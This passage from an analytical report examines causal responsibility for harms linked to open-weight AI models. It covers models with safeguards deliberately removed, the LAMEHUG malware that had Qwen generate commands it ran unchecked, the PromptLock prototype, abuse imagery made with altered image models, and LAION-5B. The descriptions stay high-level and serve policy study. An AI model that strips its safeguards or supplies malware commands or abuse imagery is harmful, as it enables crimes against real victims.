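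All these figures cover only the links that people chose to record. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their ancestry. Laufer and colleagues also treated different sizes of the same developer's model as unrelated unless the records linked them. The figures also omit any model that someone downloads and alters but never uploads, and a careful criminal would presumably not upload one.

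Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights which earlier model it was derived from. But *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that no intermediate model is missing from the collection being analyzed, and a privately altered model breaks that assumption.

### Models without safeguards

Some derivatives exist because somebody wanted a model that would not refuse. The security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for them, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The search produced 17,727 candidate entries, which the company had an AI model sort. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 12,360 of the entries were connected with removing safeguards:

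| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for the purpose | 178 |

The company did not check the sorting against human judgment or measure its error rate, so these numbers are best treated as rough estimates. They also count entries on a website rather than distinct sets of weights.

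An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 models of this kind among more than 700,000 language models on the same site. The small difference between the two studies' totals is not a measure of growth, because they searched in different ways and defined the category differently. Each study found strong growth within its own data. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the number of new models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

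The compressed copies matter more to the causal question than the totals do, because they remain under other accounts and on other sites if Hugging Face deletes the first upload. On average, each of the 3,471 models had 2.4 compressed copies, mostly made by people other than the one who had removed the safeguards. After 10a Labs had finished collecting its data, one account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that the models are still in circulation. The copies were unevenly spread, however. One producer's 192 models accounted for about 1,800 of them, so many other models must have had few or none and could well disappear with one deletion.

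10a Labs also looked for software built on these models and found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its AI classifier labeled 411 of them plainly malicious in design and the other 1,232 ambiguous. The count does not measure crimes or victims, so finding out whether released weights contributed to a harm requires looking at particular cases.

### Malware that asked a model for its commands

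In July 2025 Ukrainian government bodies received emails that appeared to come from a ministry official. The attachment was a program that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, named LAMEHUG. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) reports that the program gathered basic information about the computer, searched the usual folders for office documents, and could send the results to the attackers. CERT-UA attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) describes APT28 as a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

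The malware LAMEHUG contained plain-English descriptions of the commands it needed, whereas malware normally contains the commands themselves. It sent the descriptions over the internet to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba designed for writing code. The model returned Windows commands, which the malware ran without checking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL and describes it as the first that the group's analysts had seen querying a language model in live operations.

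For the theft of documents from one computer, the sufficient set would be roughly this:

- the attackers' decision to steal documents, and the program with its written requests
- an email sent from a hijacked account, and a recipient who opened the attachment
- the Qwen weights, running on a service that answered the requests
- access tokens, probably stolen, that let the program use the service
- a server to receive the files.

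Without the weights, the program would have had requests but no commands to run, so the other conditions in the set would not have been enough to cause the harm.

The attackers could also easily have done without the weights. Because the requests never changed, they could have put them to a model beforehand, tested the answers and included the working commands in the program. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* makes the same criticism of several incidents in which malware called a model, and adds that the generated code varied between runs and seems to have failed in a number of cases. If the attackers had prepared the commands with Qwen, the weights would still have contributed, but earlier in the chain. If they had written the commands themselves, which shouldn't take a competent Windows programmer long, the weights would have had no part in the theft. As far as anyone has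 reported, they did neither, so Qwen passes the chain test. It almost certainly fails the but-for test, however, and its contribution was small.

LAMEHUG is a weak illustration of what is special about open weights. The attackers used a copy of Qwen that Hugging Face ran for them, so they didn't need to download or alter the model. A hosting service like this can keep records and refuse customers. Google found another experimental program that sent similar requests to Gemini, its own closed model, and shut down the accounts and other assets behind it. In Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Billy Leonard of Google's threat intelligence group says Google can add protections to Gemini when it sees abuse, but he worries that hackers may be able to turn down the safeguards of models they have downloaded. That is a reasonable worry about future attacks, though it doesn't describe LAMEHUG.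 Qwen's release mattered here because it allowed a service other than Alibaba's to offer the model.

Public evidence of the resulting harm is limited. CERT-UA's alert describes what the program was built to collect, but not how many computers it infected or which documents the attackers obtained. The security company Cato Networks (2025), whose analysts counted about 270 access tokens, judged that the attackers were using the whole operation to explore the idea. Google said it saw the program in live operations, which makes a successful theft likely, but it did not document one.

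### PromptLock, which attacked nobody

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for restoring them. PromptLock, which came to light in 2025, was a ransomware program that had a language model write its working parts while it ran. Researchers at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, built it as a proof of concept, according to Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection*. The security company ESET at first took it for an active threat. Google's November 2025 list of AI malware also describes PromptLock as an experimental proof of concept.

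Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that PromptLock ran the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b locally through Ollama, a tool for running open models on one's own machines. The model wrote short scripts that could survey a computer's files, copy them out and encrypt them, on Windows and Linux.

The demonstration had no victim and so caused no harm, which means no set of actual conditions was sufficient for harm. The set sufficient for the demonstration consisted of the researchers' program and instructions, the weights, the software to run them and some machines to try the program on. The weights were a necessary part of that set because the researchers wanted to show that a model could write the scripts, and handwritten scripts would have encrypted the files just as thoroughly but shown nothing new.

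To turn the demonstration into an attack, somebody would also have had to choose a victim, get into the victim's computers and run the program there, and nobody did. PromptLock is therefore much like A2, the architecture that the developer never used. Listing PromptLock among the harms of open weights repeats ESET's mistake, because OpenAI's release contributed to research rather than to an attack.

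Unlike LAMEHUG, the prototype uses a local model and doesn't depend on an outside service, so no company could end an attack by closing an account. Criminals had already encrypted files for years with ordinary code, so the prototype isn't evidence that the model made ransomware any worse. It is also unclear from these accounts how reliably the scripts would work on a stranger's network. If a criminal copied the design and succeeded, both gpt-oss and the researchers' prototype would be possible causes of the attack.

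### Sexual abuse imagery

The third case, image models, involves real victims. Casper and colleagues state that altered versions of open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. One of their sources is a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to remove it. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) makes the same claim, but it shouldn't count as independent confirmation because Yoshua Bengio and Stephen Casper worked on both documents.

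In general, four things are together enough to produce one such image: a base model that can make realistic pictures, a modification of that model for this purpose, a computer to run the modified model, and a person who decides to make the image. Few people who want such images could train a realistic image model from scratch, and on the facts described nobody did. The image depended both on whoever modified the model for abuse and on the original developer, whose training supplied most of the model's general ability to produce convincing photographs.

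This answer would change if the base model could already produce the material without being altered. The alteration might then be unnecessary, and the developer would have contributed more to the harm. What the base model can produce depends heavily on its training data, which is one reason Casper and colleagues consider filtering abuse imagery out of that data a basic precaution.

Open weights contribute far more to the harm here than in the LAMEHUG case. A company that runs an image model on its own servers can block a request, close the account and report the user. When the model runs on the user's home computer, no company sees the request. The user still freely chooses to commit a crime, but open weights remove several obstacles that might have prevented it.

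We know too little about this case, given how serious it is. "Most common" is only a ranking, so it doesn't show how many images came from open models and how many from other tools. The ranking also depends on which tools investigators can identify. A claim about the whole category also can't establish that a particular developer's weights were used for a particular image. Investigators may find the model file if they have the offender's computer, but they may never learn which model was used if they have only the image.

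### When does the original model drop out?

Suppose an altered model has caused harm and can be traced back to a base model released years earlier. The base model's developer might argue that the model has changed so much since then that none of their work remains in it.

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, a child model is by definition the result of training that starts from its parent's weights. We can write this as

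θ_child = θ_parent + Δ,

where θ stands for the full list of weights and Δ for the changes that later training made to them. The equation does not prove that the parent mattered. For any two models of the same shape, related or not, some Δ will get us from one to the other. Nor does it help the developer to point out that the child runs perfectly well without the parent's file. The child's maker needed the parent to produce the child, and under the chain test that link is enough. Deleting the original from Hugging Face afterwards doesn't change how the child came about.

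Later training could remove the parent model from the set of contributing causes if it were so extensive that the starting point no longer mattered. Training always has to start from some weights, so the question is whether it mattered that the parent's weights already contained something learned.

In principle, an experiment could show whether the altered model needed the base model's original training. Researchers would give an untrained network of the same design, with random weights, exactly the later training that the altered model received, then test whether it can do what the altered model did. For example, the altered model might successfully plan a break-in in 60 attempts out of 100. If the network that started from random weights never succeeds, the original training was needed. If it also succeeds 60 times, the original training was unnecessary for this purpose, and the base model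 does not count as a contributor.

A test of whether a released base model contributed to a later harm has to compare using that model with starting from random weights, not with starting from another company's finished model. Success with a rival's model would show only that the first model could have been replaced, and the first model would still count as a contributor.

The experiment would usually count against the developer. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge and varied collection of data, and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* similarly separates a first stage that gives a model general abilities from a later stage that specialises it. A few hours of fine-tuning on a narrow task will almost never replace what the model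 learned in the first stage. Quantizing a model is not meant to replace any of it, so the base model stays in the set for all the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, if it was in the set for the models they were copied from.

The number of generations between a model and its ancestor is a poor guide to how much of the ancestor's learning remains. Forty light adjustments may leave nearly all of it in place, while one very long training run could bury it. Laufer and colleagues compared models' public records, such as licences, languages and task labels. They found that two fine-tuned children of the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, and that the recorded task changed in 23% of cases of descent. The study did not compare the models' weights or capabilities. Since a maker can change a label without changing any weights, these findings don't show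 that a parent's influence fades quickly.

A base model can also contribute to a harm through one of its properties but not another. When someone removes a model's safeguards, the developer's safety training no longer has any effect, but the knowledge and fluency from pretraining remain. If the harm depended on that knowledge, the base model contributed to it, even though the released version would have refused to help. A merged model may have inherited the property that mattered from only one of its parent models, while the other supplied only unrelated abilities.

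Tracing a model's ancestry only through its starting weights can miss contributors. A tree of starting weights would show Qwen and Llama as the parents of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on examples generated by R1. It would leave out R1, which is probably among the contributors to a harm like the 30-step break-in.

Hardly anyone will run the full experiment on a large model, because even the later training can be expensive to repeat and the developer who did it may have kept the data secret. A cheaper check is to give the same task to the base model under controlled conditions, with its safeguards disabled. If the base model succeeds, it already had the ability, and the contribution of the later training is in doubt. If it fails, it may still have supplied half of what was needed, and an investigator would have to compare the amount of training before and after the release. If the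 later training was slight, it is fair to presume that the base model contributed. That presumption is much weaker if a new developer trained the model for as long again on different data, and without the full experiment there may be no way to know.

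## Shared code, datasets and hosting platforms

The stranger who altered the company's model needed its weights, software to run the training, examples to train on, and a website where the fraudster could find the result. Other people usually provide the last three for free.

A machine-learning framework, such as PyTorch, is software for writing and training models. It does arithmetic on very large tables of numbers and calculates how each weight should change during training. A training library sits on top of a framework and adds ready-made routines for common jobs, so that fine-tuning a model takes fairly little new code. A public dataset supplies training examples. A hosting platform distributes copies of all of these, and some also run models for visitors.

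Nearly every modern AI system depends on shared code, datasets or hosting platforms. If the company trained its model in PyTorch, that framework's programmers pass the chain test for the pensioner's loss, just as the inventors of the transformer do. They also pass it for almost every other harm and benefit of AI. Yet nobody investigating the fraud would contact them. Most people would call the framework a background condition, like the oxygen in a house fire, but that term needs explaining.

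### Causes and background conditions

Suppose somebody makes a fake nude picture of a female politician with three tools. The first is NumPy, a general library for numerical calculations. The second is PEFT, a Hugging Face library for adapting models with relatively little computing power, often by training small add-ons called adapters. The third is an adapter that somebody trained, using both libraries, to produce nude pictures of her. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes real adapters of this kind. All three tools pass the chain test.

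One way to separate them comes from Hart and Honoré, who suggested that, out of all the causes of an event, we pick out the unusual ones and the deliberate human acts. A match needs oxygen to light, but oxygen is nearly always there, so we say that striking the match lit it. By this standard, we would pick out the adapter and treat NumPy as background. PEFT is somewhere in between, because people who adapt models use it routinely but almost no one else has heard of it.

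However, what counts as normal depends on who is asking. A fire crew may treat oxygen as the problem, while the police look for an arsonist. Reckless driving is common, but it still causes crashes. If fake nudes became common enough, the adapter would be treated as a normal background condition even as more women suffered from it. Normality helps decide which causes are worth mentioning. Hart and Honoré applied it only to conditions that already qualified as causes, so it can't rule out NumPy as a cause.

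Tools can also be compared by how specific they are to the harm. Astronomers and bank analysts use NumPy, and people use PEFT for many harmless models, but the adapter has hardly any use beyond making such pictures. Whoever trained it could expect them and presumably wanted them, while NumPy's programmers had no reason to think of them. This difference is evidence about blame, but a general-purpose tool can be as much a cause of a harm as a specialised one, whatever its maker intended.

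We can also ask whether changing the tool would change the harm. Unlike the other two questions, this one is about causation, and it is close to Lewis's idea of influence. If the adapter were trained on photographs of a different woman, she would appear in the picture instead. A change to PEFT might make the training slower or require a bigger computer, but the victim would be the same. There is almost nothing to change in NumPy, because no version of it could do arithmetic correctly for astronomers but not for people making fake nudes.

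How much a library influences a harm depends on which harm we mean. PEFT has little influence on one picture of one woman, but it may have a good deal on the fact that hobbyists have made thousands of these adapters, because it makes them cheap and easy to train. NumPy has very little influence on either harm, though it is still a cause of both under the chain test. People who call it a background condition usually mean that it isn't worth mentioning or that its makers did nothing wrong, and they are right in both cases.

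### The LAION-5B dataset

A dataset is harder to classify, because its contents help determine what a model can produce. The best-known example is LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION published for AI research. According to LAION (2023), the dataset had more than 5.85 billion entries drawn from a public index of the web. The entries contained links to images and some text, but not the images themselves, so anyone training a model on the images had to download them from the original websites.

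*Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), by the child-protection non-profit Thorn, traces how the LAION-5B dataset was later used. Hugging Face and the company Stability AI had helped to pay for the dataset. In October 2022 another company, Runway, released Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image model trained on data from LAION-5B. Runway had built on earlier work with researchers at a Munich university, and Stability AI had provided the computing power.

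In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) relied largely on hashes, short codes calculated from an image that can be used to identify copies of it. Child-protection organizations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images, so the researchers could look for matches without viewing the pictures. They also searched for images similar to the matches, and outside organizations checked the new candidates. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team went through more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 images, which the researchers thought was probably "a significant undercount".

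LAION took the dataset down on 19 December and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It had tried to filter out illegal material before publishing, but 404 Media, a technology news site, found public chats showing that LAION's leaders had known abuse images might get in. That matters for blame because it means they could have foreseen the problem.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared its entries with more than 16 million hashes from a British and a Canadian organization, as well as Thiel's, and removed 2,236 links. It also removed about 65 million entries from the fuller of two new versions because they combined suspicious wording with a very high score from software for detecting unsafe images. Somebody with an old copy can delete everything that is missing from the new list, and the much larger second cut keeps the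 few links to abuse images hidden among millions of harmless ones.

LAION describes 2,236 links as an upper limit and adds that more than half were probably dead. The limit covers only images its partners had already identified, so it doesn't contradict the researchers' view that their own count was too low. The dead links are not very reassuring either, because a link that no longer worked in December 2023 could easily have worked more than a year earlier, when the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 collected their images.

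It is unclear whether the abuse images in LAION-5B contributed to the abuse imagery that people later made with the model trained on it. According to Thorn, a model can learn to produce such imagery directly from abuse images, if there are enough of them, or by combining what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from innocent pictures of children. If the second way was enough, LAION-5B contributed to the later imagery, but the illegal images in it may not have. Testing this would require training the same model on the cleaned data and comparing the two versions.

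Thorn also argues that a model trained on abuse images has different weights from one trained without them, so those images have shaped everything it produces. This is true, but it doesn't show that leaving them out would have prevented harm, because the model might still produce slightly different abuse images. A better reason to care about the training data is that using a record of a child's abuse to build a product wrongs that child, whether or not it makes the product more dangerous.

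Thorn itself doubts that cleaner data alone would have prevented much of the later abuse. The offenders it studied mostly used versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography. Realistic AI-generated images made up roughly 1% of the abuse files shared in the offender communities Thorn sampled.

### What the withdrawal could undo

Withdrawing LAION-5B mainly helped with models not yet trained, since their developers could use the cleaned version instead. It also mattered that the dataset contained only links, because when a website deletes an image, the link stops working in every old copy. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, such removals had already begun when the findings came out.

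None of this affected people who had already downloaded the images. The Observatory warned that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central body hosts the data. In 2024 Thorn found what looked like another copy of LAION-5B on Hugging Face, which disabled access after Thorn reported it.

Removing the dataset also did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel had recognized this from the start. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that legitimate platforms could stop offering the older Stable Diffusion for download. The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed it the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset. A researcher, David Evan Harris, had asked Runway about the model days earlier, though the company called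 the removal a planned retirement of old research models. Thorn noted that people could still download the model from other sites, including GitHub and Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

### Hosts that keep control

LAION had no further part in Stable Diffusion 1.5 once the developers had downloaded their images. A host, however, sends out a new copy of a file with every download. If somebody downloads an adapter and later misuses it, that download is one of the conditions that produced the harm. Because the host supplied the file, we don't have to treat it as having merely failed to act.

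A host that only stores files can delete them or restrict who gets them. People who want Re-LAION-5B, for example, have to give their affiliation and agree to use it for research. Deleting a model doesn't remove the copies people already have, but Casper and colleagues note that it can make the model much less accessible. A host that runs a model, like the service LAMEHUG used, can also refuse individual requests.

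A hosting platform can delete models, but users can upload saved copies elsewhere. In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users who had saved copies then uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model" and set up a separate website for finding them.

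The ban clearly did not keep all the material offline, but those 5,000 were only about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted, and searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Some of the other deleted material may have survived elsewhere. Even so, the ban probably deterred people who were merely curious, even if it did not deter determined users.

Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent, but it seems to enforce this rule mostly when somebody complains. In 2025 journalists reported hundreds of adapters for making sexual images of female celebrities, and the company removed some of them. In 2026 the publication Transformer found that many others remained and that most of the users it had identified still seemed to have accounts. One user was offering more than a dozen adapters for making nude pictures of people in and around politics.

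Hugging Face also has a service called Spaces, where visitors can use a model on the site instead of downloading it. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a test by AI Forensics, a European non-profit. AI Forensics took the nine most popular image-editing Spaces on 25 June 2026 and asked each to show a woman topless, using an AI-generated picture to avoid harming a real person. Seven did. Of all the Spaces AI Forensics audited, only 3% checked the images they produced.

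AI Forensics also set up a decoy Space that made no images and collected 1,081 requests in a week. According to IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual ones, or about 53 requests, involved apparent minors. The decoy did not measure what visitors obtained elsewhere, but the result for the nine real Spaces suggests that many would have succeeded. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, said that Hugging Face had no platform-wide safeguards and left them to each developer. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities.

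Hugging Face as a whole is a general-purpose tool like NumPy, with many harmless users. But Hugging Face can delete one adapter or filter one Space and leave everything else working, whereas NumPy's developers cannot refuse a calculation to one user. The site's general usefulness is therefore a poor excuse for continuing to offer a file that was built for abuse, especially after somebody has reported it.

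## Public knowledge, rediscovery and the claim that someone else would have done it

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for tools like ChatGPT, told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023).

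People who use this excuse may be making any of three claims:

- The work was already known, so anyone who wanted it could have found it elsewhere on the day of publication.
- Somebody else would soon have rediscovered it.
- A rival would have released something equivalent.

The claim that information was already public is easier to check than the claims that others would have rediscovered it or that a rival would have released it, because it depends on whether an earlier source exists. The other two claims require predicting other people's research or a decision that the rival may not have made yet.

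Not everyone can use public knowledge. A trained biologist can follow a journal article that most people can't understand. If a model explains the article to someone who couldn't have followed it, that person gains a new understanding, even though every fact in the explanation was already in a library.

### What a backup does to a contribution

Suppose a company releases a model on Monday, and a rival plans to release an equally good one on Friday. A fraudster downloads the company's model on Tuesday and uses it two weeks later. Under the sufficient-set test, the company contributed to the fraud and the rival did not. The rival's model is in the same position as A2, the architecture the developer never used.

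Nefsky's conditions can lead to the opposite conclusion about the company. Nefsky (2016) writes in *Featured Philosop-her* that a contribution helps only if it makes progress toward the outcome. If the rival was certain to release its model on Friday, and the fraudster was certain to use it if he had no other model, the fraud could not have failed for lack of a model. The company's release was then superfluous, like the bucketfuls on the ship with infallible pumps.

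If the rival was likely but not certain to release its model, the company's release could still help cause the harm, but the company had a weaker reason to hold back. In Nefsky's account, the strength of such a reason depends on how serious the outcome is, how much the act could contribute to it and how open the outcome still is. If the rival was almost certain to release its model, the outcome was only slightly open.

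A reason weakened this much may hardly matter when the harm is a single fraud. If there is a 90% chance that the rival would have supplied the fraudster at the same time, the company's release adds only a tenth of the expected harm, which the benefits of the release could easily outweigh. The reason matters much more if the harm is an epidemic, because a tenth of the expected deaths is still a great many.

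A developer who claims that someone else would certainly have provided an alternative needs good evidence that it would have worked about as well for the harmful purpose, that the same people could have found and used it, and that it would have reached them in time. A comparable model that thousands of people have already downloaded may meet this standard, but a rival's announcement of a planned release does not, because companies change their plans. OpenAI, for example, delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing.

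The claim that someone else would have done it also runs into difficulty when the someone else is another company making the same decision. Suppose two companies each intend to release a dangerous model whatever the other does. The harm would not occur if both held back, so at least one of them must contribute to it. Yet each could claim that the other's release made its own superfluous, which would imply that neither contributed.

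The best way out is to deny that a rival's intention to release a model guarantees that it will, since a company, unlike a pump, can change its mind. As long as both companies could still hold back, it remains possible that too few will release a model for the harm to occur, so both releases help bring it about. Nefsky did not write about competing AI companies, and her conditions don't settle whether a firm intention leaves the outcome open. But if they allowed each company to use the other as an excuse, they would be of little use in the very cases she designed them for.

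### How long replacements take

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs, but at first withheld the weights of the larger versions. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, report that the company was worried about mass-produced fake reviews, comments and news. OpenAI released the larger versions in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

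Two master's students at Brown University trained their own version of GPT-2 and published it in August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced the model. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, which would make it futile to hold back the weights. OpenAI released the full model that November.

The students showed that GPT-2 could be replicated, but not that OpenAI's delay in releasing it was futile. They worked from OpenAI's published description, so their six months shows how long it took to copy the model, not how long it would have taken to invent it. They also copied it partly because OpenAI had withheld it. Many people who could have downloaded GPT-2 could not have trained it, so the delay may have hindered spammers even if it did not hinder governments.

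Replacements for a released model can now arrive much faster. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss. Neither company is likely to have planned and trained such a model in a few weeks, so both were probably already developing theirs when gpt-oss came out.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by five to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. Such estimates are relevant to a company considering releasing the weights of the world's most capable model. A company whose model is only the best open one needs to know when another open model will match it, which could be sooner or later than the average lag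 suggests.

The lag also depends on what developers decide to do. If the companies that publish the best open models all stopped, the lag would grow. Each company can truthfully say that its own releases matter little because the others also release models, but together those releases help keep the lag short.

### Turning months into incidents

Suppose a release makes a capability available four months before anyone else would have, and criminals use it for three frauds a month. They will have committed 12 frauds by the time someone else would have made it available.

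Whether the release added those 12 frauds or only brought them forward depends on what eventually stops the fraud. Suppose the company releases the model on 1 January and the replacement would have arrived on 1 May. If banks introduce a complete defence on the following 1 January regardless of the release, the fraud lasts 12 months instead of eight, and the release adds 12 frauds (36 instead of 24). But if banks always need eight months to respond after the capability appears, there are 24 frauds either way, and the release only makes them happen four months earlier.

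If the date of the defence is fixed, the expected number of extra incidents is the monthly rate multiplied by the expected number of months by which the release brought misuse forward. Suppose there are three frauds a month, and there was a 50% chance that a rival would have released on the same day and a 50% chance that it would have done so four months later. The release then brought misuse forward by an expected two months, for an expected six extra frauds. It is therefore more informative to estimate how much later someone else would have done it than to say only whether they would have.

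The two readings of "non-superfluous" can also give very different answers, as this example shows. If criminals used the company's model for all 36 frauds, the company contributed to all 36 under the sufficient-set test. But in Nefsky's sense it helped to bring about only the first 12, if the replacement was guaranteed to arrive on 1 May and do the same damage from then on.

### Marginal risk

Developers usually discuss replaceability in terms of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method for assessing it:

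1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how great the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though this does not mean they were wrong.

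Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for automatically finding security holes in software, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop and older face-swapping tools could already produce such images, but an open model fine-tuned to depict a particular woman makes this much easier for people without any skill. Both judgments date from February 2024. The one about software security needs repeating as models improve, which Kapoor and colleagues expected.

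The harm a model adds also depends on the size of the existing risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise matters far more for heart attacks than for shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people, so developers should state the added risk in absolute terms. A model that makes a common fraud slightly easier could do more damage than one that makes a very rare crime much easier.

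Marginal risk is essentially the but-for test applied in advance to a range of possible harms. A developer can use it to judge what its decision is likely to change. It can't show that the developer won't contribute to a harm, because a criminal may well use the new model even if an older one would have worked.

Kapoor and colleagues say their method does not settle whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it covers only dangers people have already identified.

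### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

OpenAI relied partly on marginal risk when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether the larger of the two models would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that the model would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model performed nearly as well as a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained for misuse.

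*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares a version of gpt-oss trained for misuse with the existing open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. On biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the misuse version scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI had not trained the other companies' models for misuse, so the comparison probably understated what they could do. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

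Besides making the comparison, OpenAI judged that the misuse version stayed below its own threshold for "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity. This second test is an important safeguard because it doesn't become easier to pass when a rival releases something dangerous.

Petropoulos and colleagues call OpenAI's approach a "moving target" and object that it depended on internal frameworks without external oversight. METR (2025), an outside organisation that tests AI models, did review OpenAI's methods for estimating the worst case, but it did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights, a decision that remained OpenAI's.

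Wallace and colleagues say they relied more on the comparison than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do so little once the weights are out. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It argues that developers should not make open releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones, because nobody can withdraw released weights. The second argument is stronger, because a company that finds a mistake in its comparison after an open release can no longer act on it.

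### If every developer uses the others as its baseline

Critics of marginal risk object that if each developer compares its model with everyone else's, none will seem to add risk, however dangerous the models become.

As stated, the objection fails if developers compare their models only with those already released. Write R₀ for the risk before any release, R₁ for the risk after one release, and so on up to Rₙ. Then

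Rₙ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁).

Each term in brackets is the marginal risk of one release, and the terms add up to the whole increase in risk. If total risk has gone up, at least one developer must have added to it.

However, developers may ignore small additions. Suppose they treat an addition of less than five points on a risk scale as insignificant, and each release adds four. After ten releases the risk has risen by 40 points, although no release made an addition that developers would count as significant. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of this "boiling frog" problem, in which many minor increases eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies use different baselines, which makes the total harder to track.

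The objection succeeds when developers count releases they only expect. Suppose three companies are about to release equally dangerous models, and any one of them would cause the full increase in risk. Each assumes the other two will release theirs, calculates that its own release adds no risk, and releases its model too. The three calculated marginal risks add up to zero, although the actual increase is large. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

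Some companies' safety policies include a version of the claim that someone else would have done it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Under the versions then in force, Anthropic and OpenAI could relax their precautions if a competitor had a similarly capable model with weaker precautions. Both argued that keeping stricter precautions in that situation would do little to reduce the overall risk.

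Williams and colleagues doubt that an unsafe model reliably adds little harm when a competitor has already released a similar one. A company may misjudge the competitor's model, since even its own is hard to assess. Some harms also depend on the number of users, so a second unsafe chatbot could reach people who never used the first. And criminals may be able to do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

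One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also has a logical limit, because withholding one model today would not return the world to 2023.

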